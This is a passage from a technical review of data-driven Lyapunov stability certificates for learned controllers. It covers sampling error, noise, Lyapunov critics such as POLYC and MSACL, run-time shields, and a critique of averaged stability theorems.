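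In the oscillator example, η is about 600 on the unit disc. Starting from (1, 0), the bound on V between half-turn samples is 8.4, and the true peak is 3.9. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the allowance is 0.0075, because it shrinks with the square of the step. An engineer can then enlarge a sublevel set by that amount and know that the motion stays within the larger set. Either bound, however, requires a limit on the speed or curvature of the motion, and finding that limit takes knowledge of the machine as well as the transitions.

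### Actions held between samples

Most digital controllers read the state, compute an action and hold it until the next reading. The averaging identity still applies, but the velocity inside the integral depends on the current state and the held action. The quotient therefore includes the effect of holding the action, which the Lie derivative of the ideal closed-loop system omits because that system updates its action continuously.

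Holding each action for a full time step, instead of updating it continuously, can make a stable system unstable. Suppose dx/dt = u, with the controller u = −10x and V = x². With continuous updates, the Lie derivative is −20x² and the state converges. With held actions, each step multiplies x by 1 − 10Δt. At a step of 0.25 seconds that factor is −1.5, so the state overshoots the target and diverges. The Lie derivative is still negative at every sampling instant, just after the controller has updated its action, but V more than doubles over each step. The difference quotient is therefore positive and correctly indicates divergence, whereas the Lie derivative wrongly indicates convergence.

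According to the review *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), stability under sampling requires an explicit bound on the sampling interval, not just an assumption that the rate is high enough. *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee* (Osinenko, Beckenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses such a bound. If continuous control can make V fall at a rate w(x), holding the control constant for a short enough Δt preserves at least half of that fall, or w(x)·Δt/2 per step. In the example, this requires Δt ≤ 0.1, half the value at which the system stops converging.

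Osinenko and colleagues prove that the state enters a small ball around the target and stays there, but not that it reaches the target itself. The error from holding an action is at most a constant times Δt², where the constant depends on the highest speed anywhere in the region. Near the target w(x) goes to zero, so this fixed bound eventually exceeds the decrease in the Lyapunov function. A smaller ball requires a shorter time step.

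### Jumps in the motion

When a robot's foot lands, its velocity jumps, and V may jump with it. The change in V over the time step is then the integral of the Lie derivative plus the jump. Dividing this change by the time step gives an estimated rate that depends on how often the sensors record. An impact that raises V by 0.01 adds 0.1 to the estimated rate at a step of 0.1 seconds and 10 at a step of one millisecond. Shortening the step makes the estimate worse because V has no finite rate of change at the impact.

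The discrete-time condition avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by the step:

V(s′) − V(s) ≤ −W(s),

where W is now any continuous function that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (2018) proves that this condition gives asymptotic stability in discrete time. V may rise at an impact as long as the rest of the step makes up for it. But the length of the step is now part of the system. If the controller runs at a different rate, the map from one state to the next changes, and V has to be checked again.

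### Sensor noise and the best step

The averaging identity assumes exact readings. Suppose instead that sensor errors put each computed value of V off by up to ε. The difference between two values is then off by up to 2ε, and dividing by the time step gives an error of up to 2ε/Δt. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, analyse this trade-off for noisy functions in general. In the present notation, to leading order, their bound on the total error is

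|V̈|·Δt/2 + 2ε/Δt.

The first term grows with the step and the second shrinks. The sum is smallest when they are equal, at Δt = 2√(ε/|V̈|).

For the spring at (0, 1), the Lie derivative is −1 and V̈ is 2. If ε = 0.001, the best step is about 0.045, as these values show:

| Time step | Error from averaging | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.000 | 2.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
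| 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.089 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.120 |

At a step of 0.001, the noise can be twice as large as the rate being measured, so even the sign of the quotient is unreliable. A fast sensor is still useful, because an engineer can form transitions from readings further apart in time.

V̈ is usually unknown and varies from state to state, so Shi and colleagues choose h without estimating V̈ separately. They evaluate V at times 0, h and 4h and compute the ratio |V(4h) − 4V(h) + 3V(0)|/(8ε), which is about 3 at the best step. If the ratio is too small, noise dominates and they lengthen h; if it is too large, they shorten h. The procedure requires only the noise level.

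A recording also contains the state before s, which allows a more accurate estimate. The central difference subtracts the value of V one step earlier from the value one step later and divides by 2Δt. *Differentiation methods as a systematic uncertainty source in equation discovery* (Khilchuk, Markov and Hvatov, 2025) shows that its averaging error shrinks with the square of the step, while its noise error still grows as 1/Δt. In the spring example, the best step is about 0.09, where the total error is about 0.017, a fifth of the best value in the table. The paper also finds that clean and noisy data call for different methods, and that heavy smoothing can mask real variation. In a Lyapunov fit, smoothing could hide a brief rise in V.

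The same trade-off affects estimates of a controller's long-run reward. *PhiBE* (2024) finds that sampling more often reduces discretisation error but increases variance, so reaching the same accuracy takes more samples. *Managing Temporal Resolution in Continuous Value Estimation* (2022) derives a best time step that depends on the amount of data, and confirms the trade-off on simulated control tasks.

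### Why randomness inflates the penalty

Randomness in the motion affects the quotient differently from sensor noise. A continual random force displaces the state by an amount proportional to √Δt, so its contribution to the quotient grows only as 1/√Δt. A random action held for one step changes the velocity, and its contribution is about the same at every short step. Chang and Gao's controllers choose actions at random during training, so transitions from the same state vary even in a simulator without noise.

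When the motion is random, it is natural to require V to fall on average over the possible next states. One recorded next state gives an unbiased estimate of that average change, but the penalty replaces negative values with zero. For example, if V is equally likely to rise at a rate of 1 or fall at a rate of 3 from some state, it falls at a rate of 1 on average, so the correct penalty is zero. But the penalties computed from single transitions are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so they average 0.5.

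More transitions do not remove this bias, because their average penalty converges to 0.5. The bias also affects the fit, since training can lower the loss by flattening V in the directions in which chance moves the state, even if V already falls on average. Sensor noise has the same effect wherever it can change the sign of the quotient. A positive loss is then no longer evidence that V is wrong.

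Reinforcement learning has a well-known version of this problem, because its loss squares a prediction error that depends on a random next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that squaring adds a term proportional to the variance of the next state's value, which more data do not remove. Zhu and Ying (2019), in *Borrowing From the Future*, explain that an unbiased gradient requires two independent next states from the same starting point, while a real trajectory provides only one. Two samples are enough for a square because the product of two independent errors averages to the square of the mean error, but the maximum cannot be written as such a product.

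Averaging over several next states before taking the maximum shrinks the bias. If the quotient is normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 2, the average penalty is 0.40 with one next state, 0.08 with four and 0.004 with sixteen. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) uses this kind of average and warns that the loss may still be positive for a valid V. Averaging this way requires a simulator that can restart from the same state many times. *Neural Lyapunov Function Approximation with Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (McCutcheon, Gharesifard and Fallah, 2025) instead takes the expected change in V from a learned model of the next state, which reduces the variance but introduces the model's errors.

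### Allowing for noise in the condition

Mitrai and Tang's constraints assume noise-free data, because a single rise in V caused by noise could rule out a good V. For experimental data, they suggest letting V rise by a small slack at each step and penalising the slack. *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* relaxes the condition for noisy robot-arm data to V̇ + λV ≤ ε, where ε is now an allowed rate of violation. If this holds everywhere, V falls whenever it is above ε/λ, so the state ends up near the target.

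The term λV is essential. *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data* omits it and requires only V̇ ≤ ε, choosing ε after training as the smallest value that fits all the samples. Such a value exists for any finite recording, even one from an unstable system, and the condition allows V to keep growing at the rate ε for ever. The paper nevertheless concludes from a fit with ε = 4.89 that an aircraft was stable. The altitude samples were also 30 seconds apart, which is too far apart to reveal any oscillation with a period under a minute.

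Slack makes it possible to fit V to noisy data, but confirming that V falls requires a stricter condition. If each value of V may be off by ε, only a measured fall of more than 2ε shows that V fell. Near the target, the fall is too small relative to the error to meet this condition. For the spring moving through its rest position at speed r, V falls by about 0.043·r² over a step of 0.045, while the same sensors produce an error of up to 0.002·r in the difference. Below a speed of about 0.05, the recorded pair is not enough to tell whether V rises or falls.

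## How does the fitted function change the training of a controller?

The fits described so far keep the controller fixed and adjust V until it decreases along the recorded transitions. The same measurements can also train the controller, because an increase in V may be due to a bad action rather than a bad V. Chang and Gao call a candidate V used to score a controller's actions in this way a *Lyapunov critic*.

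### Policy gradients and the advantage

In reinforcement learning, a controller usually chooses its actions at random during training, with probability density π(a | s), so that it tries alternatives. The *advantage* Â(s, a) estimates how much more future reward follows from action a in state s than from the controller's average behaviour there. The estimate comes from the recorded rewards and from a second network, the value function, which predicts the future reward from each state. A policy-gradient method moves the controller's weights in the direction of the average of

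Â(s, a) · ∇log π(a | s).

Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantages describe the controller that collected the data, so a large step can make the controller worse. Chang and Gao use *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which removes the incentive for large steps. Let r be the new probability density of a recorded action divided by the old one. PPO maximises the average of

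min(r·Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â),

where clip holds r between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a transition with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once its action is 20% more likely than before. One with a negative advantage stops once its action is 20% less likely.

### Chang and Gao's algorithm

Chang and Gao named their algorithm POLYC, for policy optimisation with Lyapunov critics. Each round starts with the fitting loop described earlier, which runs the current controller and adjusts V to its transitions. Two further steps train the controller:

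1. Compute the reward advantage of each transition and blend it with a penalty for any rise in V.
2. Update the controller by PPO with the blended advantage, and update the value function.

The blended advantage is

Â_β = (1 − β)·Â + β·min(0, −(V(s′) − V(s))/Δt),

where β is a weight between 0 and 1. If V rises, the second term is negative and makes the action less likely. If V falls, the term is zero. The reward plays no part in fitting V, so it can serve another purpose. For simulated walking robots, Chang and Gao reward forward speed and use V only to keep the joints near an upright posture.

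One update can be worked out by hand. Take a cart whose velocity is the controller's action, so dx/dt = u, with V = x² and Δt = 0.1. The controller draws u from a normal distribution with mean −kx and standard deviation 1, starting from k = 0.5. Suppose a batch contains two transitions from x = 1, and the reward favours small actions:

| | u = 0.5 | u = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | 1.05 | 0.85 |
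| Difference quotient | 1.025 | −2.775 |
| Reward advantage | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Penalty term | −1.025 | 0 |
| Blended advantage, β = 0.5 | −0.31 | −0.20 |

The slope of log π with respect to k is −1 for the first action and +1 for the second. With the reward alone, the average gradient is −0.4, and a learning rate of 0.1 lowers k to 0.46, which weakens the pull towards the target. With the blended advantage, the gradient is about +0.056 and k rises to 0.506. The second action gets no credit for bringing the cart closer to the target, so the update changes direction only because the penalty on the first action is large enough.

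k would still have decreased at any β below about 0.44. This threshold depends on the scale of V, which POLYC's loss does not fix. If V were a tenth as large, β = 0.5 would lower k to 0.483, even though V would rise and fall in the same places.

Chang and Gao also tried adjusting β during training as a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that should grow while a constraint is violated. They saw little difference and left it out. (Their printed formula lowers β when V rises on average, which is probably a sign error.)

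A penalty that is the same for every action in a state has no average effect on the controller, because ∇log π averages to zero over the controller's own actions. If V rises at the same rate whatever the controller does in that state, only a change in V can help.

### A new controller needs a new V

Suppose a motor supplies the restoring force and friction of the mass on the spring, using the controller u = −x₁ − x₂. Then V = 1.5·x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² is a valid Lyapunov function, and at the state (1, −1) V falls at a rate of 2. Now suppose training stiffens the controller to u = −4x₁ − x₂. The system is still stable, but at (1, −1) V rises at a rate of 1.

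V still falls along the old transitions from (1, −1), so fitting V to them will not correct it. POLYC's penalty discourages the new controller's action there, although the problem lies in V. Any change to the controller can therefore change whether the critic, V, is a good Lyapunov function for it.

POLYC refits V in each round, and PPO's clipping discourages the controller from moving far from the one that collected the data. But V stays fixed while the controller takes several gradient steps. Chang and Gao call for estimating V's rate of change at stored states under the new controller, but a stored next state cannot supply this because it resulted from the old controller's action. They suggest correcting for the difference by importance sampling, which weights each transition according to how likely the new controller is to choose the recorded action, but they leave this to later work.

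### How the loss can fall without better control

The penalty for a rise in V depends on both V and the controller, so training can remove a violation by changing either one. Sometimes the loss reaches zero even though the machine performs badly. If the cart's controller outputs u = 0 everywhere, the cart never moves, so it never approaches the target. With V = x², the sampled Lyapunov risk is still zero because V never changes. The loss can also be zero when a controller cancels the spring's friction. The mass then oscillates for ever, but its energy never rises, so V can be the energy.

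Requiring V to fall by a margin excludes both examples, but a freely fitted V can still meet this requirement when the controller is bad. Suppose the controller u = x drives the cart away from the target, and the recording covers only positions from 1 to 2. V can be zero at the target, rise to a peak at x = 1, and fall from there to x = 2. It is then positive at every sample and falls on every recorded transition, so a loss with a constant margin can be zero even though the cart is moving away from the target.

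A task reward may discourage such behaviour, but then stability depends on the reward again. Other designs constrain V or change the data it must fit.

### A critic built from costs

*Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control With Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains V to match target values. Its Lyapunov actor-critic, which preceded POLYC, defines a cost c as the expected distance of the next state from the target. The critic L(s, a) learns to predict the accumulated cost, either over a fixed number of steps or over the whole future with a discount factor γ. In the discounted version, the training target is c plus γ times L's value at the next state. L is the sum of the network's squared outputs, so it is never negative.

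This critic exposes the motionless cart. At x = 1 the cart incurs a cost of 1 at every step, so with γ = 0.99 its discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and stays there. The example also shows that discounted cost is not automatically a Lyapunov function, since it is finite and constant for a machine that never reaches its target. Han and colleagues therefore impose the fall as a separate constraint. On average over stored transitions, the controller π must satisfy

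L(s′, π(s′)) − L(s, a) + α₃c ≤ 0,

where α₃ is a positive constant. A Lagrange multiplier increases while the left side is positive and decreases while it is negative. Training changes the controller in the direction that lowers L at the next state. Han and colleagues keep the recorded action a in the second term because the controller could otherwise satisfy the constraint by choosing actions that raise L at the current state.

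The method needs transitions recorded with their actions and costs, and it can reuse old ones. It assumes that distance from a target or reference describes the goal, and it has no separate reward to maximise. The constraint encourages stability but doesn't enforce it at each step, because it averages over transitions, so a fall in the function's value on one can offset a rise on another. Han and colleagues prove a stability theorem for averages over the states that the current controller visits in the long run, but the stored data also include states that earlier controllers visited.

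*A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) tightens the constraint as training succeeds, because meeting the constraint lowers the multiplier, m. The paper's formula requires the next value of L to be, on average, at most m/(1 − m + m²) times the current one. This is a fall of about 1% per step at m = 0.9 and a third at m = 0.5.

*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) shows that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, is a special case of training a controller to decrease V. If V is the cost and α₃ = 1, then V(s′) − V(s) + c(s) equals c(s′), so reducing its average reduces the average cost. Other choices of V and α₃ give different updates. A controller trained with REINFORCE may still be unstable, because training may stop before the condition holds.

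### Replaying old states through a learned model

The learned model that McCutcheon and colleagues use to average out randomness also lets them reuse old data with any new controller. They take a stored state, let the current controller choose an action instead of using the recorded one, and compute the change in V from the predicted next state. The method assumes that the model is accurate for the new actions, including those that no earlier controller tried. The model predicts a normal distribution with independent errors in each state variable, so it cannot represent correlations between those errors.

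McCutcheon and colleagues also reverse the sign of POLYC's penalty. Their controller maximises a mixture of task reward and Lyapunov loss, so it is rewarded for visiting states where V rises. They argue that POLYC's penalty keeps the controller where V already falls, which prevents the region from growing. Visiting states where V rises supplies the data needed to correct V there, and the bonus disappears once V falls.

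This reversal makes it harder for the controller and V to lower the loss together, because the controller is now rewarded for the violations that fitting V removes. But the bonus also rewards actions that really are destabilising. McCutcheon and colleagues found that an equal mixture of reward and bonus worked best. The method directly encourages exploration, and it encourages stability only through the task reward and the better-fitted V.

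### Judging several steps at once

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, argue that single transitions give too little information about long-term behaviour, especially early in training when V is still inaccurate. They store sequences of n transitions and require, for every k up to n − 1,

V(x_{t+k}) ≤ (1 − α₃)ᵏ · V(x_t),

with less weight on later steps. They also penalise V wherever it lies outside the range from α₁‖x‖² to α₂‖x‖². In their experiments α₁ = 1, α₂ = 2 and α₃ = 0.15. These bounds rule out the V that slopes down as the cart runs away. At x = 1 it could be at most 2, and at x = 2 it would have to be at least 4.

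Each later state in a sequence also receives a label, which is positive if the state's distance from the target after k steps is at most √(α₂/α₁)·(1 − α₃)^(k/2) times the starting distance. With these constants, a state with a positive label may be 30% further away after one step, but must be closer than at the start from the fifth step onwards. On a state with a negative label, the loss is reversed and penalises V for meeting the decrease condition. A bad transition therefore pushes V to register the failure, whereas in POLYC it can push V into a shape that makes the transition look acceptable. No V that respects both bounds could satisfy the condition on a negative sequence, so the reversed loss matters mainly while V is still outside the bounds.

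The controller then receives a *stability advantage*, a weighted average over k of (1 − α₃)ᵏ·V(x_t) − V(x_{t+k}). Unlike POLYC's term, it can be positive, so the method rewards a rapid fall in V as well as penalising a rise. For the cart with V = x², the one-step value is 0.85 − 0.7225, or about 0.13, for the action u = −1.5, and about −0.25 for u = 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues reuse old sequences when fitting V by applying importance sampling, an option Chang and Gao left open. They weight each sequence by the product of its ratios of new to old action probabilities, capping each ratio at 1. If the new controller is 80% as likely as the old one to choose each of ten actions, the sequence has a weight of about 0.11. The cap limits the variance but leaves some bias, because actions that have become more likely never gain weight.

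The method needs complete sequences with their action probabilities, and its theory assumes deterministic motion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a neural V gives no strict formal guarantee, so this design also encourages stability without enforcing it.

### Accepting or rejecting actions at run time

Enforcing a Lyapunov condition while the machine is running requires a check on each action and a fallback for when an action fails. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing stabilising controller as the fallback. At each step, the algorithm tries to update a critic that predicts future cost. The critic's new value must be below the last accepted value by at least a margin ν, and must lie between two increasing functions of the distance from the origin. If the update succeeds, the learned controller can continue; otherwise, the critic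 keeps its last accepted weights and the fallback acts.

Switching freely between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller stabilises it alone. CALF avoids this by limiting the number of successful critic updates. The critic's value is never negative and must fall by at least ν with each success, so a starting value of 10 and ν = 0.1 allow at most 100 successes. After that, only the fallback controller acts, and it makes the system converge. The proof holds even if the critic is inaccurate or its value fell only because its weights changed. A smaller ν allows more learning but may delay convergence. CALF learns from its own transitions without a model of the motion, but it assumes that the motion is deterministic and that the fallback stabilises the system from every starting state.

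Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, apply the idea after training. Their wrapper takes a trained controller and its value function, and chooses at each step between that controller and the fallback. The choice depends on how the current value compares with the best so far and on a random draw. Adjusting the draw's settings trades performance against reliability in reaching the goal. The wrapper leaves the controller and value function unchanged and needs no new training data. An earlier version, *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025), proves that with probability 1 the fallback takes over permanently after a finite time. The wrapper ensures that the machine eventually reaches the goal, but Malaniya and colleagues point out that it does not stop the machine from entering forbidden states on the way.

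A *shield* instead corrects the action itself. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, add a learned correction to a classical robot-arm controller. During training, they discourage violations of V̇ + αV ≤ 0 with a penalty. At run time, they replace each proposed torque with the closest one that meets the condition. The motor torque τ enters the arm's equations linearly, so the Lie derivative has the form a(x) + b(x)·τ, and the replacement is

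τ* = τ − b · max(0, a + b·τ + αV)/‖b‖².

For the cart at x = 1, with V = x² and α = 1, a is 0 and b is 2. The shield changes a proposed action of 0.5 to −0.5, which makes V fall at exactly the required rate of 1.

The formula fails where b = 0, because the action then has no effect on the rate of change of V. At those states, V has to fall fast enough whatever the action is. Suppose a motor pushes a mass along a frictionless track. If V is x₁² + x₂², b is zero whenever the velocity x₂ is zero. V does not fall at those states, so no force satisfies the condition. If V is instead 1.5·x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², b is zero on the line x₁ = −2x₂. V falls there at a rate equal to V itself, so the shield can always satisfy the condition if α is at most 1.

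The shield also needs a model to compute a and b. Cirrincione and Fagiolini learn the unknown part of the motion from data and physical equations, and add a safety margin of ‖∇V‖ times the model error. In their setting the gradient may be as large as 600, so a model error of 0.01 could change the rate of change of V by 6. The shield enforces the decrease condition only as reliably as the model predicts the motion, and only if the motors can deliver the corrected torque.

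*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares encouragement alone, through a Lyapunov term in the reward, with encouragement plus enforcement by a run-time shield. The controller also decides how long to hold each action. Removing the shield made it wander over a much wider region and collect less reward per step. With the shield, it needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode. The paper attributes the difference to the shield's effect on training as well as its protection in use, since the controller can learn to hold actions for longer when the shield intervenes in time.

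## Is it enough that the function falls on average?

A Lyapunov function V has to fall at every state in a region, and no finite recording contains every state. Han and colleagues saw this as the obstacle to using Lyapunov's method without a model, because an engineer would have to check infinitely many inequalities. For their Lyapunov actor-critic, they replaced these inequalities with a single one, averaged over the states the controller visits, and gave a theorem that this is enough for stability. Several later methods rely on similar theorems. The averaged inequality can help in training, but it is a poor test of stability because V cancels out of it.

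### The averaged condition

Let c(s) be the average cost at state s under the current controller, such as the expected distance from the target one step later. The theorem makes two assumptions about the closed-loop system. The distribution of the state must approach a unique *stationary distribution* q, meaning one that a further time step leaves unchanged. The starting distribution must also have positive density at every state whose cost is at most some constant b. V then has to satisfy

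α₁·c(s) ≤ V(s) ≤ α₂·c(s)

at every state, and

E[V(s′) − V(s)] ≤ −α₃·E[c(s)],

where α₁, α₂ and α₃ are positive constants and E is the average over the transitions of an infinitely long run. In such a run, the states s are distributed according to q.

By the theorem, the expected cost tends to zero from every starting state with cost at most b. Han and colleagues call this stability in mean cost. Their definition requires convergence but not stability in Lyapunov's sense.

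### Why V cancels

If s has distribution q, then so does s′, because a time step leaves q unchanged. V therefore has the same average at s′ as at s, so the left side of the averaged condition is zero and the condition becomes 0 ≤ −α₃·E[c(s)]. Since the cost is never negative, this holds only if the long-run average cost is zero.

Suppose a faulty controller leaves a cart at x = 1 or x = 2, each with probability one half at every step. The average of V is then the same before and after a step, whatever values V takes at these two positions. With c = x², the average cost is 2.5, so the condition fails for every V. If a controller's long-run average cost is zero, every V that satisfies the two bounds meets the condition, including c itself, so the choice of V never affects the result.

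The cancellation requires V to have a finite average under q. A later version of the theorem ensures this by clipping the cost at a maximum c̄, so that V is at most α₂c̄.

The proof by Han and colleagues contains the same cancellation in another form. They add up the changes in V over N steps, and the intermediate values cancel, leaving the last value minus the first. When this difference is divided by N, the first value's term tends to zero as N grows, and the last value's term cannot be negative. *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee* (Yao, Han and Yin, 2024) extends the theorem to plants with several local controllers, each with its own Lyapunov function. Its proof explicitly reaches a stationary average cost of zero, so the local functions all cancel too.

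Lyapunov's method is attractive because it lets an engineer infer where the system ends up from what happens in a single step. The averaged condition loses this advantage because evaluating it requires already knowing q, which describes where the system ends up. An engineer who knows q can compute the average cost directly.

Other versions of the condition reduce in the same way. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* requires the average change in V to be at most −k times the average of V(s) − λV(s′), with k positive and λ below 1. After cancellation, the average V and the average cost must both be zero. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang et al., 2019) adds a disturbance w and requires the average change in V to be less than the average of η‖w‖ − (α₃ + 1)c. This reduces to an upper bound on the average cost relative to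 the average disturbance, and the bound again does not involve V. With no disturbance, the printed condition becomes 0 < −(α₃ + 1)·E[c], which is impossible.

Averaging only over chance avoids this problem. *Lyapunov Criterion for Stochastic Systems and Its Applications in Distributed Computation* (2019) requires V to fall in expectation within a fixed number of steps from each starting state. A rise at one state therefore cannot be offset by a fall at another, so the shape of V matters. In one of the paper's examples, V falls in expectation after every two steps from any start.

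### Trouble with the assumptions

If the long-run average cost is zero, the system ends up at the target and stays there, so the stationary distribution puts all its probability on the target, or on the set of zero-cost states if there are several. Han and colleagues write q as a probability density, but no density can put all its probability on a single point. Yao and colleagues say their assumption requires that every state can be reached from every other, but a system that never leaves its target can't reach any other state from there.

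Randomised controllers have a more practical difficulty. They usually keep disturbing the machine even at the target, so the average cost isn't zero, though it may be small. De Priester and Sanfelice (2026), in *Intrinsic Closed-Loop Practical Asymptotic Stability in Discrete-Time Reinforcement Learning*, argue that exact convergence to zero error is practically impossible to guarantee with neural networks anyway. Allowing a slack κ in the averaged condition would limit the average cost to κ/α₃, but V would still cancel out.

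The averaged condition also can't establish convergence from every starting state, only from almost every one at most. Han and colleagues argue that if one starting state failed to converge, its cost would affect the average because the starting density is positive there. But a single state has probability zero under a density, so its cost doesn't change the average. For example, a damped pendulum released exactly upright stays upright, while almost every other start ends with it hanging at rest.

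Clipping the cost creates another gap. The version of the theorem with a clipped cost concludes that the system is *mean-square stable*, meaning that the average squared distance from the target tends to zero, but its averaged condition doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each step doubles the state x with probability 1/4 and otherwise sends it to zero, where it remains. The average clipped cost tends to zero because the chance of still being away from zero shrinks fourfold at each step, and the averaged condition holds with V equal to the clipped cost. But the system isn't mean-square stable, because x² quadruples with probability 1/4 and otherwise becomes zero, which leaves its average unchanged.

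### A guarantee from finitely many steps

That version appears in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, whose preprint tries to make the averaged condition checkable with finite data. The data consist of M independent trajectories, each T steps long, and the cost is c(s) = min(‖s‖², c̄). The theorem requires the sample average of

V(s′) − V(s) + α₃c(s)

to be at most −ε, for some positive ε. It also requires trajectories long enough to represent the long run:

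T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)), with b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)·c̄.

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the state distribution approaches q. If both requirements hold, the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the system is mean-square stable, and this bound rises with M and T.

The two requirements contradict each other. Summing along one trajectory, the intermediate values of V cancel again, and the average becomes

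(V(s_{T+1}) − V(s₁))/T + α₃ · (average cost).

Neither V(s_{T+1}) nor the average cost can be negative, and V(s₁) is at most α₂c̄. The expression therefore cannot be below −α₂c̄/T, and neither can its average over M trajectories. For the sample average to reach −ε, the trajectories must be short enough:

T ≤ α₂c̄/ε.

No recording can satisfy both the upper limit and the length requirement, so the theorem never applies. If b₁/ε is at least 1, raising it to the power 1/(1−γ) cannot make it smaller, so T must be at least (α₂ + α₃)c̄/ε, which exceeds the upper limit by at least α₃c̄/ε. If b₁/ε is below 1, then α₂c̄/ε is also below 1, and even a one-step trajectory is too long.

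The preprint's own settings show the size of the gap. They are c̄ = 1000, α₃ = 0.005 and ε = 0.0001. The formula for V includes the term 0.01·c(s), so α₂ is at least 0.01. Taking it to be exactly 0.01 gives these lengths:

| | Steps per trajectory |
|---|---|
| Used in training | 250 |
| Most that the sample average allows | 100,000 |
| Fewest that the theorem allows, γ close to 0 | 150,000 |
| Fewest that the theorem allows, γ = 0.5 | 22.5 billion |

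A larger α₂ raises both limits, but the lower one stays at least 50,000 steps above the upper one.

The length requirement also lacks a factor of 2. In the proof, ε must exceed the error from finite length, which is 2b₁·T^(γ−1). At the shortest length that the printed requirement allows, this error is 2ε, so ε minus the error is −ε. The formula for the probability squares this difference, which removes the negative sign and makes the mistake easy to miss.

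Even if the length could be infinite without breaking the other requirement, the bound would be of little use. With the preprint's M = 20 trajectories, it would guarantee stability with a probability of about 6 in 10 billion. Reaching 95% would take about 94 billion trajectories.

The assumption about γ also excludes many stable systems. It requires the distances between the state's distribution and q over the first T steps to add up to at most 2T^γ, where two distributions with no overlap are 2 apart. A system that halves its distance from the target at each step and starts from a continuous range of states never reaches the target exactly, so its distribution stays at a distance of 2 from q. The total is then 2T, which exceeds the limit from the second step onwards.

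A better proof probably could not rescue the theorem in its current form, because over an infinitely long run the average of V(s′) − V(s) + α₃c(s) equals α₃ times the average cost, which is never negative. A sample average below zero can only come from the fall in V between the start and end of a finite recording. Suppose a machine starts at distance 10 from its target, moves to distance 1 in one step and stays there. With V = c = x² and α₃ = 0.005, the sample average over 250 steps is about −0.39, far below the required −0.0001. It turns positive only after about 19,700 steps, although the machine makes no progress after the first.

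Published criticism of these theorems is hard to find. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* appeared in the journal *Automatica* in 2026, and *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (2026) cites it as giving finite-sample stability guarantees.

### L-REINFORCE on a cart and pole

The preprint also derives a training algorithm, L-REINFORCE, from the averaged condition. The cancellation affects this too. When the changes in V are summed over a trajectory, the controller can influence only the final value V(s_{T+1}) and the costs along the way. The gradient for an action at time t therefore weights ∇log π by

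α₃·[c(s_{t+1}) + … + c(s_T)] + V(s_{T+1}).

Apart from a constant factor, this is the REINFORCE weight plus one final value. The similarity follows directly from the cancellation, although the preprint describes it as surprising. The final printed formula omits α₃. With α₃ = 0.005, the omission reduces the weight of the final value relative to the costs by a factor of 200.

To test the algorithm, the researchers trained a controller to balance a simulated pole on a cart and bring the cart to the centre (x = 0). At each step, the controller applied a force of −10, 0 or 10 newtons to the cart. The cart started anywhere within a metre of the centre, with the pole almost upright. In the plotted trajectories, L-REINFORCE stabilised the system from several starting positions. With REINFORCE, the cart did not settle at the centre and the pole's angle kept oscillating.

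This is encouraging but limited evidence. The preprint shows example trajectories without reporting how many training runs succeeded. The two methods also used different costs, distance from the target for REINFORCE and squared distance for L-REINFORCE. The final V may also have helped, since its network learns to predict costs beyond the end of the recording. The result cannot confirm the guarantee, because the controller gives each of the three forces a positive probability in every state and so sometimes pushes the cart even when everything is at rest at the target. If it keeps choosing forces at random, its long-run average cost cannot be zero.

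### What the average offers in training

The Lyapunov actor-critic avoids the full cancellation during training because its stored transitions do not come from the current controller's long-run behaviour and each update changes the controller only through V at the next state. Since V predicts accumulated cost, each update favours actions expected to reduce future cost, as in an ordinary actor-critic method.

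The training objective also rewards randomness in the controller's actions, to encourage exploration. The Lagrange multiplier on the averaged inequality shifts the weight towards reducing cost while the inequality fails, and towards exploration once it holds. This can be useful whether or not the inequality proves anything about stability.

The experimental results are mixed. On a simulated gene network, Han and colleagues tested their trained controllers from 20 random starting states, and every trajectory converged to the reference signal. Under controllers trained by soft actor-critic, a standard method without the Lyapunov constraint, the trajectories diverged or oscillated. However, *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* reports that the Lyapunov actor-critic had a lower average cost than a cost-based soft actor-critic on only four of ten tasks. Gill and Constantiescu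 found that the Lyapunov actor-critic held a pendulum steady but further from upright than their own method did, and that its V often rose along the simulated trajectories.

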